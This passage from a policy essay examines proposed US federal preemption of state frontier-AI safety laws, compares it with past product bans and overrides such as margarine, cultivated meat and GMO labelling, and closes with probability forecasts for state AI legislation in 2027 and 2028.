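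The bill would also override some state law outside section 9. It would make licensed auditors immune from lawsuits over catastrophes involving models they had assessed, except for deaths or serious injuries caused by their wilful misconduct. An auditor who was merely careless could lose its licence but would owe the victims nothing. The immunity may persuade more firms to offer audits, but it weakens their reason to be thorough.

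### What the bill offers in return

The FRONTIER Act is stricter in several ways than the state laws it would displace. A developer would have to report the theft of a model's weights even if no one had been hurt, which would close the largest gap in the state reporting rules. Fines could reach $1 million for each day of a violation, so a company that hid a theft for 30 days could owe $30 million, compared with $1 million in California if a court counted the delay as a single violation.

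The bill's thresholds depend on spending as well as revenue. A developer that has earned $200 million over three years and spent $3 billion on AI would be exempt from most of California's SB 53 because its annual revenue is below $500 million, but the federal bill would require it to publish and follow a safety plan and pay for a yearly audit.

A licensed auditor would also assess the largest developers, those with over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years. The auditor would judge whether their precautions were good enough for a model's expected benefits to outweigh its catastrophic risk. In Illinois, the auditor mainly checks whether a company has followed its own plan.

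The Secretary of Commerce could also suspend the development or use of a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk. A provisional order would last up to 45 days, and a final order up to 90, with renewals if the danger continued. None of the three state laws gives officials this power.

The Secretary of Commerce would appoint the official who writes the rules and licenses the auditors, so an administration that wanted a "minimally burdensome" standard could choose someone who would set low requirements. State attorneys general could sue developers who broke the federal rules, but they couldn't strengthen weak ones. One institution would make the whole decision, which is the danger of a ceiling that Buzbee described.

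Broadband Breakfast reports that Trahan's new summary of the bill, dated 19 November, calls instead for floor preemption, which would leave in place state laws more protective than the federal one. Illinois could then keep its audit rule if federal audits turned out to be lax.

A federal floor gives developers less of what they want, because they would still have to check every state for stricter rules. Someone would also have to decide what "more protective" means. A state might require faster incident reports than the federal law but accept less qualified auditors. A judge could compare the two laws one duty at a time and keep the faster deadline, or compare them as a whole and find no clear answer. Congress would do well to specify the duty-by-duty comparison in the statute.

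### What Congress gave the states in 1998 and 2016

Two earlier overrides help in judging these offers. For three years, the Internet Tax Freedom Act of 1998 barred states and cities from taxing internet access or singling out online commerce for taxes. Its supporters feared that thousands of local tax authorities would stifle a young industry, much as supporters of AI preemption now fear that state laws will stifle AI.

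The states got some concessions but no money to replace the lost taxes. States that already taxed internet access could continue, every state could collect ordinary sales taxes on the same terms as before, and a commission that included state and local officials would study the issue. The act was also supposed to expire, but Congress extended it repeatedly and made it permanent in 2016. The last states to tax internet access had to stop in 2020.

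A three-year preemption of state AI laws could also be extended. By the time it expired, developers would have built their businesses around the lack of state rules, and they would lobby to keep it. The risk is greater than with a three-year ban on taxing internet access, which makes states lose some revenue, because a dangerous model that states can't regulate might do irreversible harm.

The 2016 override involved a Vermont law, passed in 2014, that required labels on food made with genetically modified ingredients. Manufacturers failed to block the law in court, then asked Congress for a national system of voluntary labels. The House agreed in 2015, but the Senate did not. By the time Vermont's law took effect on 1 July 2016, several large companies, including General Mills and Mars, had said they would label their products nationwide rather than make special packages for one small state.

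Congress then passed a compromise that President Obama signed on 29 July. It overrode Vermont's law but made disclosure compulsory nationwide. Companies could print words, a symbol, or a code that shoppers had to scan with a phone. The override applied immediately, but the Agriculture Department didn't finish its rules until December 2018, and companies had until January 2022 to follow them. As a result, neither Vermont nor the federal government required disclosure for over five years.

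Vermont's experience suggests that state laws can improve a federal bargain. Food companies accepted compulsory labels only when the alternative was a state law already in force. Similarly, the 2025 moratorium in Congress included no safety duties, but a year later, when three states were regulating frontier models, Obernolte and Trahan proposed audits and emergency powers. Other things had also changed, including what the models could do, so the state laws may not be the only reason.

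The delay in 2016 is easier to learn from. Section 9 of the FRONTIER Act has no delayed start, but the government would have 180 days to issue the minimum requirements for safety plans and the rules for licensing auditors. Agencies often miss such deadlines. Congress could avoid a gap by letting state laws stand until the federal duties take effect.

### How much does a patchwork cost?

Supporters of preemption most often argue that companies can't cope with a different law in every state. In a statement from Rep. Jay Obernolte's office, California Democrat Scott Peters praised the FRONTIER Act for setting uniform standards "instead of a fifty-state patchwork". But the number of laws matters less than whether they conflict.

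Suppose a developer with $500 million in annual revenue spends $2 million a year to comply with one state's safety law, and $100,000 more for each state that copies it. If all 50 states had the same law, the developer would pay $6.9 million a year, and replacing those laws with a single federal one would save it $4.9 million, or about 1% of its revenue. If each state instead required different tests and documents, and complying cost $2 million per state, the developer would pay $100 million a year, and a single federal law would save it $98 million, or almost 20% of its revenue.

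The frontier safety laws are much closer to the first case, since a developer can satisfy all three by following the strictest rule on each point. The laws exempt most start-ups, so Trump's complaint about start-ups hardly applies.

The patchwork argument applies better to laws on how people use AI. A ten-person company that sells hiring software may have customers in 30 states and no lawyer on staff. If those states defined discrimination differently or required different assessments, the company might have to give up some customers. But the FRONTIER Act would leave most of those laws in place. The argument is therefore weakest for the laws the bill would remove.

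Little direct evidence exists on what state AI laws cost, and forecasts for similar laws have varied enormously. The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank with funding from technology companies, estimated in 2022 that 50 different state privacy laws could cost the economy more than $1 trillion over ten years. It assumed that every state would pass a law and that each law's costs would add to the others', but many states have copied each other's privacy laws.

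Before Vermont's labels arrived, an industry-funded study predicted that a similar law in New York would cost a family of four about $500 a year. Another study for a consumer group estimated the cost of labelling at $2.30 per person. Per person, the first estimate is more than 50 times the second, largely because it assumed that companies would switch to more expensive ingredients rather than just print new labels. Estimates for AI laws will depend just as much on whether developers change their models or only file extra documents.

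The content of a rule can also matter more than the number of states that have one. California's privacy agency narrowed its draft rules on automated decisions in 2025, and its staff estimated that this cut the first-year cost to businesses from $834 million to $143 million. A badly written federal law could cost businesses more than several modest state laws.

### Who wants preemption

Politicians in both parties oppose preemption. In June 2025, 17 Republican governors, led by Sarah Huckabee Sanders of Arkansas, asked Congress to drop the ten-year moratorium. Florida's governor, Ron DeSantis, who had signed the first ban on cultivated meat, also opposed federal preemption. A year later, more than 200 state legislators asked Congress to take preemption out of the Obernolte–Trahan draft. They were 104 Democrats, 98 Republicans and one independent, according to Axios' *Trahan faces progressive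 pushback over federal AI regulation plan* (2026).

These politicians disagree about how strictly to regulate AI but agree that states should be able to decide. They also have a stake in the outcome, because preemption would shift power from state officials to Washington. A Republican governor's opposition to preemption is therefore weak evidence of support for AI safety laws, though the governor may still be right to oppose it.

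AI developers have mostly favoured overriding state laws. OpenAI asked the White House in March 2025 to shield companies from state AI laws in return for voluntary cooperation with the government, and the donors to Leading the Future have spent heavily on candidates who favour a single national standard. Anthropic opposed the 2025 moratorium. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said ten years was far too long to restrict the states when the technology was changing so quickly and Congress had no plan.

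Ride-hailing companies usually won when they took their disputes with cities to state governments, where taxi companies had few allies. AI developers have had more trouble getting Congress to override state laws, partly because governors and attorneys general already have close ties to their states' delegations. Parents' groups and musicians also opposed the moratorium on state AI laws, which gave conservative senators a reason unrelated to catastrophic risk to vote against it.

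Democrats in Congress were split over the 2026 proposals. Some wanted to compromise with Republicans and others wanted sweeping regulation, according to Roll Call's *Rush to regulate AI divides Democrats in Congress* (2026). Tech Policy Press' *Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* reports that the leaders of the House Democrats' commission on AI said the June draft "cannot serve as the basis for productive dialogue". Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports that a safety group also thought the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI.

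### After the midterms

None of these bills has come close to passing. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reports that no AI bill had reached the House floor by mid-September. The FRONTIER Act was still in committee then (LegiScan, *FRONTIER Act*, 2026). If Congress doesn't pass it before the new members take office in January 2027, it will lapse and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

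Democrats will then control both chambers. In *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, Smith (2026) expects that this won't end the patchwork of state laws but could bring a federal standard. The new majority is unlikely to pass a broad moratorium, and Trahan's move towards a federal floor suggests she thinks her party will accept one.

But Trump can veto a bill until January 2029, and he would get little of what he asked for in the March framework from a law that let states go further than the federal government. Most bills will still need 60 votes in the Senate. A compromise is possible, perhaps with uniform federal rules for incident reports and minimum standards for everything else, but each side may prefer the current situation to the other's bill.

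Delay favours the states. The New York and Illinois laws start to apply on 1 January 2027, two days before the new Congress begins. Once developers have the staff and procedures in place to comply, a federal override will save them less, and legislators will have some evidence of what the state laws do. The administration can still sue in the meantime, but it would need to persuade a judge that a particular state law is invalid.

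## How far past bans can predict AI regulation

Unless Congress overrides them, states could treat AI much as they treated margarine or cultivated meat. Reference-class forecasting, which means predicting a case from what happened in similar ones, could be used to estimate how likely this is. *From Nobel Prize to project management* calls this method taking an "outside view".

The psychologist Daniel Kahneman learned the value of the method about 50 years ago, while writing a textbook with colleagues. In an interview that Conversable Economist (2023) quotes, he recalls that everyone in the group expected to finish in about two years. When he asked one member how other groups writing new curricula had fared, that member remembered that about 40% had never finished and the rest had taken at least seven years.

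The right comparison was obvious for a textbook. When it isn't obvious, Kahneman advises choosing more than one reference class and thinking harder if they lead to different predictions. For AI regulation, even the most natural class, attempts to ban new products, is difficult to use because we don't have a complete list of them.

### The cases people remember

In *Innovation and Its Enemies*, Juma (2016) argues that disputes about the morality, health effects or environmental risks of a technology often hide economic worries. Bates (2016) lists the book's nine cases: coffee, printed Korans, margarine, farm machinery, alternating current, refrigeration, recorded sound, and genetically engineered crops and salmon. Juma chose technologies that met resistance, so the book can't show how often new technologies meet resistance. Most of the nine also became common, which may make resistance look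 more futile than it usually is.

In *Paths Untaken* (Verfassungsblog, 2022), Matthijs Maas, who studies AI governance, describes technologies that people delayed, abandoned or never built. They include nuclear-powered aircraft and most of the 31 to 38 nuclear weapons programmes that states started or considered. In England, inventors and investors neglected mechanised sawmills for centuries because they wrongly believed that Parliament had banned them. Maas thinks we underestimate such restraint because we easily forget technologies that nobody built, and may assume afterwards that they would never have worked.

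Maas had a longlist of about 160 candidate cases, many of which still needed proper study. AI Impacts, a research group, has a similar collection of technologies that somebody had a strong incentive to pursue but didn't. Its *Resisted Technological Temptations Project* describes looking for candidates by brainstorming, asking people and searching related work. *Incentivized technologies not pursued* lists three that the group has investigated: geoengineering, nuclear power and vaccine trials that deliberately infect volunteers. These collections can show how restraint happens, but they can't show how often it happens.

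The resulting error could be large. Suppose incumbents try to ban 40 products and succeed with 10. If historians write about nine of the successes but only six of the 30 failures, a reader will find nine bans in 15 attempts and conclude that incumbents win 60% of the time, when the true figure is 25%.

Failures are easier to count for recent bills. Legislators in seven states had introduced bans on cultivated meat by the end of May 2024, according to Fortune (2024), but only Florida and Alabama had enacted them. Tennessee shelved its bill after legislators argued that it would restrict consumers' choices. Green Queen's *In Some US States, Efforts to Ban Lab-Grown Meat Hit A Snag* lists nine states where bills against alternative proteins had failed. Texas was one of them but later passed a ban, and Florida's ban also followed a failed attempt, so a failed bill may only delay a ban.

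Most AI bills fail too. MultiState's *2025 State of State AI Policy* counts 1,208 AI bills in 2025, of which states enacted 144, or 12%. In 2024, they enacted 99 of 634, or 16%. Using a slightly lower total for 2025, the Institute for Family Studies found that only 26 of the new laws directly regulated AI companies.

The subject of a bill also matters. *Analyzing the passage of state-level AI bills* (Denford, Dawson and colleagues, 2026) examined 386 bills introduced by October 2025. States had passed 39% of those on responsible governance, which the paper describes as mostly standard institution-building, but only 15.5% of those on transparency and trust. A state bill to restrict AI will therefore probably fail, whatever its motive.

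### Dangerous technologies as a second reference class

AI could also belong with technologies that people restricted because they seemed dangerous. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) reviewed 43 studies that use the history of nuclear technology to think about AI.

Nuclear power shows how much safety rules can hold back a technology without banning it. *Muddling Along Is More Likely Than Dystopia*, from AI Impacts, points out that no American plant begun after 1978 was completed until 2023. *What stops valuable technologies from being pursued?*, also from AI Impacts, estimates that safety oversight made American plants ten times as expensive to build. It emphasises public opposition, memorable accidents and the incentives of regulators, who take the blame if something they approve goes wrong but get little credit if it goes well. None of these requires an incumbent, so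 this reference class predicts strict rules on AI after a serious accident, even if no threatened industry asks for them.

Other bans succeeded partly because powerful groups had little to lose from them. The few companies that made most of the world's chlorofluorocarbons, the chemicals that damaged the ozone layer, earned only a small part of their revenue from them and could sell substitutes. AI developers would find it much harder to give up frontier models, which are central to their business.

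Few people would now want to repeal the law against child labour, though protectionism was one motive for it. During the Depression, Americans became keener to end child labour partly because adults wanted the jobs that children were doing.

Maas lists features that seem to have helped people abandon technologies in the past, including a long and uncertain development path with nothing profitable to sell along the way, control by a single institution, and public aversion. Cultivated meat has that kind of development path. Maas thought all the features were weak or absent for AI, and AI developers have since found many more paying customers.

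### Comparing six cases

The table scores four past disputes and two kinds of AI law on features that might affect whether a restriction passes. "Evidence of harm" means the evidence legislators had when they acted. Scores marked with an asterisk are judgements, while the others follow fairly directly from records of sales, spending or lobbying, or from how the product works.

| | Organised incumbents | Users before the vote | Newcomers' resources | Evidence of harm | Ease of supply from outside the state |
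|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Margarine | High | Medium* | Medium* | Medium* | High* |
| Direct car sales | High | Medium* | Medium* | Low* | Medium* |
| Cultivated meat | High | Low | Low* | Low* | Low* |
| Ride-hailing | High in cities, low in state capitals* | High | High | Medium* | Low |
| Frontier AI | Low* | High | High | Medium* | High |
| AI in licensed work | High | Medium* | Mixed* | Medium* | High for chatbots, low for vehicles |

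The score for users of cultivated meat is the easiest to defend. Before Florida and Alabama passed their bans, only two American restaurants had sold it, according to the Cato Institute. Industry experts quoted in Quartz's *Seven states have banned a product most people couldn't buy* thought cultivated meat could take 10 to 15 years to become common in shops.

The score for evidence of harm from frontier AI is the most debatable. After several cyber incidents, lawmakers are increasingly concerned about developers losing control of their models, LaCasse reports in *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress' AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond*. The score would be "low" if only catastrophes that have already happened counted, but it might be "high" if expert warnings were also given weight.

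Cultivated meat received the harshest treatment despite very little evidence of harm, so such evidence doesn't seem to have had much effect on the outcomes. It also had the fewest users, and the newcomers selling it had little money. Ride-hailing had many users and well-funded newcomers, and most American bans on it collapsed. But with five features and only four past cases, almost any weighting of the features could explain the results.

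Frontier AI most resembles ride-hailing, except that it has no equivalent of the taxi companies. The last column matters too, because a state can fine a developer but would struggle to keep its residents off a website or stop them from running a model they had already downloaded. It can much more easily control the therapists and doctors it licenses, so we should expect many AI restrictions to govern what professionals may do, as the Illinois therapy law does.

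### What incumbents' support reveals about motive

Suppose we initially think a bill is equally likely to be protectionist or a genuine safety measure. Suppose also that incumbents back 90% of protectionist bills and 30% of safety bills. Among 100 bills of each kind, they would back 90 protectionist bills and 30 safety bills. If we then learn that incumbents back the bill, the probability that it is protectionist is

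90 / (90 + 30) = 75%

In this example, incumbents' support raises the probability from 50% to 75%. If they don't back the bill, it falls to 10 / (10 + 70), or 12.5%, which is a larger change.

If incumbents back 80% of safety bills, their support raises the probability only slightly, to 90 / (90 + 80), or 53%.

The second set of numbers is probably more accurate for therapy laws. We would expect an association of social workers to support almost any reasonable rule on AI therapy, because its members know the subject and the rule hardly burdens them. Its support is therefore weaker evidence of a protectionist motive than it first seems. The first set may suit frontier AI better, since translators or truck drivers would have little reason to campaign for a law on safety plans unless it also protected their jobs. They didn't lead the campaigns for such laws, which is fairly strong evidence against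 a protectionist motive.

How well a bill's rules fit the evidence can help us judge its motive when knowing who supports it doesn't. Suppose 60% of protectionist bills forbid some use that the evidence suggests is helpful, but only 20% of safety bills do. If a bill backed by incumbents contains such a rule, the probability that it is protectionist rises from 53% to 77%. This assumes that incumbent backing and such rules are independent among bills with the same motive. That kind of assumption often fails for a sponsor's speech and a witness list, because a sponsor who works closely with an association tends to repeat its arguments.

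The result also depends on how common protectionist bills are. If only 20% of bills like this one are protectionist, incumbents' support in the first example raises the probability to 43%, not 75%. All of these percentages are invented, and real bills often have mixed motives, but the calculation shows which facts would be worth collecting, above all how often occupations support safety rules that don't protect them.

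### Is AI too different?

AI threatens many more occupations than margarine or ride-hailing did, and many of them have associations that already know their state legislators. This is the best reason to expect the old pattern to recur. Juma told TWAS that the dynamics of resistance "have not changed at all". In Spooner's interview, *When people become innovation's greatest threats*, he says that people resist losses of income, identity, worldview or power, and resist more strongly when they think a few people will get the benefits and many will bear the risks. AI could plausibly cause all of these losses. The therapy laws show that a profession can already win restrictions stricter than the evidence supports.

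Because AI is a general-purpose technology, most of the industries it threatens also use it, which further weakens the comparison with past bans. A law firm that fears AI competitors may still want AI to search its documents, whereas a dairy farmer had no use for margarine. AI also has over a billion users, many of whom would notice a ban immediately.

The most important difference is that AI could harm people who never use it. People who distrust cultivated meat can avoid it, so a clear label solves much of the problem. A label on a chatbot wouldn't protect a town from losing its water supply in an AI-assisted cyberattack. This can justify strict rules for AI developers, whereas a ban on cultivated meat would need good evidence that the meat is dangerous. AI Impacts also notes that the risks of earlier technologies mostly grew with the amount people built. Two nuclear plants are roughly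 twice as risky as one, but a single AI system might endanger the whole world.

Juma also told Spooner that machines can now learn some tasks faster than we can retrain the workers they replace, and called this "largely unprecedented". Faster job losses would give incumbents more reason to seek protection but less time to organise.

These objections apply mainly to frontier safety laws. A therapy app has far fewer users than a general chatbot, and most of its risks fall on the people who choose it. Past bans should therefore be a better guide to laws on AI in licensed work than to laws on frontier models.

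### Predictions for 2027 and 2028

The probabilities below are judgements based on the cases above, not the output of a statistical model.

| Prediction | Deadline | Probability | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least one more state requires frontier developers to publish safety plans | End of 2027 | 80% | No state does, although Congress hasn't stopped them |
| No state completely bans the training or release of frontier models | End of 2028 | 95% | A law that forbids either one, whatever safeguards the developer has |
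| No threatened occupation leads the campaign for a new frontier safety law | End of 2027 | 90% | Records showing that one drafted the bill or was its main sponsor |
| At least three more states restrict AI therapy | End of 2027 | 80% | Two or fewer do |
| Professional associations publicly support most of the new therapy laws | End of 2027 | 85% | They support half or fewer |
| Nevada keeps its therapy ban without exempting tools cleared by the Food and Drug Administration | End of 2027 | 80% | Nevada adds an exemption or repeals the ban |
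| No state forbids general-purpose chatbots from discussing adults' health or legal problems | End of 2028 | 85% | A law that does so |

The first prediction draws on CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, which says that a consensus is emerging on published safety plans. Its examples include bills in Michigan and Massachusetts. Few AI bills become law, which is a reason for caution, but only one state has to pass such a bill for the prediction to be correct.

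The forecast for therapy laws is based on how quickly they have spread. In 2026, at least four states followed Illinois and Nevada. Tech Policy Press (2026) finds that laws on companion chatbots went from two Democratic states in 2025 to six Democratic and eight Republican states in 2026, and reports a similar pattern in laws on mental health and professional licensing. California could also adopt a therapy law, because its legislators almost unanimously passed the bill that Newsom vetoed, and a new governor takes office in January 2027.

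Nevada is a useful test because its legislature can reconsider the ban in 2027. Troutman Pepper Locke's *Key Takeaways on Proposed State AI and Privacy Laws* (2026) lists it as one of four state legislatures not in session in 2026. The last prediction follows from Peltzman's model because so many voters use general-purpose chatbots.

If these probabilities are right, about one of the seven predictions should fail, so a single miss wouldn't refute the comparison with past bans. Some misses would matter more than others. If an association of translators or drivers led the campaign for a frontier safety law, the case that these laws aren't protectionist would be much weaker. If Nevada exempted cleared tools despite opposition from social workers, safety would seem a more important motive there than it does now. A ban on general-purpose chatbots giving health advice would suggest that having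 many users protects a product less than ride-hailing implied.

Congress could make the first and third predictions impossible to test by passing a law that overrides the state frontier laws. There is perhaps a 15% chance that this happens by the end of 2027. If it does, we should discard those two predictions instead of counting them as right or wrong. Londono (2026) notes in *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach* that any bill would have to survive a presidential veto.

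Cultivated meat will test sooner how long such restrictions last. Indiana's moratorium ends on 30 June 2027. After that, according to Whitest, sellers will have to print "THIS IS AN IMITATION MEAT PRODUCT" on every package. The Texas moratorium ends two months later. There is about a 70% chance that at least one of the two states extends its moratorium before it expires. If neither does, we should be less worried that a temporary restriction on AI would become permanent.
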